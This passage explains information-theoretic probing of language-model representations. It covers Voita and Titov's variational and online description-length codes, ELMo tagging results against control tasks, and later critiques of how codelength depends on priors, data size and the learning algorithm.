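The rule based on selectivity picks the first probe, and the rule based on accuracy picks the last.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues argue that tagging is too easy to reveal much about a representation. They recommend full dependency parsing, in which a probe must recover the whole tree. In English, the area under their curve of accuracy against complexity was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT's advantage was much clearer than in tagging, although it scored slightly below fastText on parsing in Marathi. A probe gains less by memorizing words when a task depends heavily on the whole sentence, so the choice of probe may matter less.

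### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure effort directly. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.0145 bits when p is 0.99.

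Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits. The tags for all 950,028 tokens in the training text would take about 5.2 million bits, or 5,095 kilobits at 1,024 bits each. A good probe makes the message far shorter, but Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also account for the probe. Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways.

In the **variational code**, Alice sends the weights and then the labels. Exact weights would be very expensive, so the method replaces each weight with a range of likely values, described by a probability distribution β. The total length is

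KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe, and the second is the cost of the labels. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions needs little precision and costs little to send. Training minimizes the total. Voita and Titov choose an α that also encourages training to remove unnecessary units.

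In the **online code**, Alice never sends any weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them from the same random seed. She uses this probe to send the labels up to the 0.2% mark. They then train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue in steps that roughly double the amount of data. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on, the length is

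t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where p_θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if a probe can predict well after seeing few examples.

The two codes correspond to limits that earlier researchers set by hand. Hewitt and Liang shrank the probe, and Zhang and Bowman cut its training data. With the codes, the size of the probe or the amount of data it needs adds to the score, so researchers don't have to choose a limit in advance.

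### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with Hewitt and Liang's default MLP-2. Layer 0 is ELMo's word-embedding layer, and layers 1 and 2 are ELMo1 and ELMo2. Each cell gives the real task first and the control task second:

| Layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
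| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags, because the vectors identify the word but contain nothing about its context. Yet the control labels take many more bits to send. Voita and Titov say the control code is twice as long, although the ratio in the table is 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code.

Part of this difference is built into the control task, because independent random labels have no pattern to learn. If a text had 40,000 word types and each random label carried 4 bits, any code would need about 160,000 bits on average, or 156 kilobits, whatever the vectors contained. A long control code is therefore not evidence that a representation encodes grammar. The shorter real code on layers 1 and 2 is better evidence, because it shows the tags are easier to learn from those vectors than from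 the word embeddings.

The variational code also shows how large a probe each task requires. Training started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units and removed whatever did not pay for itself. These are the numbers of inputs, first-layer units and second-layer units that remained:

| Layer | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
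| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

On layer 1, the remaining probe has about 40,000 weights for the real task and 307,000 for the control task, down from about 2.07 million in the original. The real-task probe is still not the smallest that works, since Hewitt and Liang reached 97.2% accuracy with 10 units in each hidden layer.

Voita and Titov then tried ten settings, using MLP-1 and MLP-2 with 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 hidden units. On layer 0, selectivity ranged from −3.6 to 1.0 points, and control accuracy was higher than real accuracy in eight of the ten settings. The code for the real task was shorter every time. The ranges, in kilobits, were:

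| Layer | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159–163 | 254–336 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 82–85 | 468–648 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 99–103 | 611–875 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

Voita and Titov conclude that description length is stable across settings, but this holds only for the real task. On the control task, description length tends to grow as the hidden layers shrink and memorization gets harder. It therefore depends on the probe's capacity, as control accuracy does.

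For the real task, layer 1 has the shortest code in all ten settings, followed by layer 2 and then layer 0. Accuracy ranks the layers less reliably. With one random seed, the probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, but with another it scored 97.38% on layer 1 and 97.48% on layer 2. A researcher who compares these layers by code length on the real task therefore hardly needs to worry about which MLP to choose. However, all ten settings are MLPs, so the experiment does not test whether a linear probe would give the same result.

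Subtracting the real code length from the control code length would bring back a problem with selectivity. With variational codes, the difference is 385 kilobits on layer 1 and 509 on layer 2, which favors layer 2 only because the control labels are harder to memorize from that layer.

### Untrained networks

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that kept the learned word embeddings but had random weights above them. On a larger tagging dataset, the online code was 192 kilobits for the trained first layer and 294 for the random one, about 1.5 times as long. Accuracy was 97.8% and 95.7%, so the random layer's error rate was almost twice as high. The difference is proportionally larger in error rate than in codelength, although Voita and Titov present codelength as a better way than accuracy to see it.

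The two codes can also rank the trained and random networks differently. One of the other tasks was coreference, in which the probe predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On layer 2, the variational code was shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one), but the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits against 65).

### What description length still depends on

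Using description length removes the need to choose one probe, but it requires other choices. The variational code depends on α, the distribution over weights. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, since a researcher could choose α to favor certain probes. The online code avoids α but depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out. A probe that trains slowly can have a long code even if it ends up simple.

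*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) searches a family of probes for the one with the highest evidence, and uses that evidence as the representation's score. A probe's evidence is the probability of the correct labels averaged over all the weights the probe might have. A very flexible probe can fit many different sets of labels, so it usually gives any one set a low probability. The method also searches over strengths of weight decay, so a researcher does not have to fix one in advance, but the result still depends on the family of probes.

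The comparison between layers also depends on the amount of data. Whitney and colleagues repeated the ELMo tagging experiment with the online code and datasets of different sizes. With 461 examples, the code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1. With 474,838 examples, the code for layer 1 was 43% shorter. Word embeddings are apparently easier to learn from with few examples, but a probe needs context to reach a low loss.

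To remove this dependence, Whitney and colleagues set a target loss ε and measure the cost of reaching it. One of their measures is the number of examples required. With ε = 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 examples and layer 2 needed 474,838, while layer 0 did not reach the target with all the data. Another measure, surplus description length, is

Σ [L(n) − ε]₊,

where L(n) is the expected loss after n examples and the brackets replace negative values with zero. It counts only the bits spent above the target, so it stops growing once the probe reaches ε. Researchers must still choose ε and the training algorithm.

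Some studies divide the length of the code without a probe by the length with one. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this compression score to compare languages whose datasets differ in size. The score removes only part of the effect of size. Suppose that encoding a yes-or-no feature takes 1 bit per label without a probe, and 200 bits plus 0.1 bits per label with one. With 1,000 labels, the score is 1,000 / 300 = 3.3. With 10,000, it is 10,000 / 1,200 = 8.3, although the representation and the feature are the same.

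Description length can also fail to separate models. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applied the online code to versions of CoVe, a network that produces word vectors in context, to test whether better language models also give better probing results. They generally did, but codelengths were indistinguishable across a wide range of models, wider than the range for the usual F1 score. The method also requires labels from a fixed set of categories, so it does not directly apply to probes that predict distances in a syntax tree.

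Some evidence suggests that a short code reflects more than the probe. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that a property's description length was related to whether the model's own predictions were consistent with that property. This correlation does not show that the model uses the property.

Recent studies can combine description length with random labels, but whether this helps in choosing a probe depends on how the labels are assigned. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) probes a time-series model with an online code and draws control labels uniformly at random. It treats a probe as selective if it compresses the real labels but not the random ones. But when each example has its own random label, no probe of any size can compress the labels on average, so this control cannot help a researcher choose between probes.
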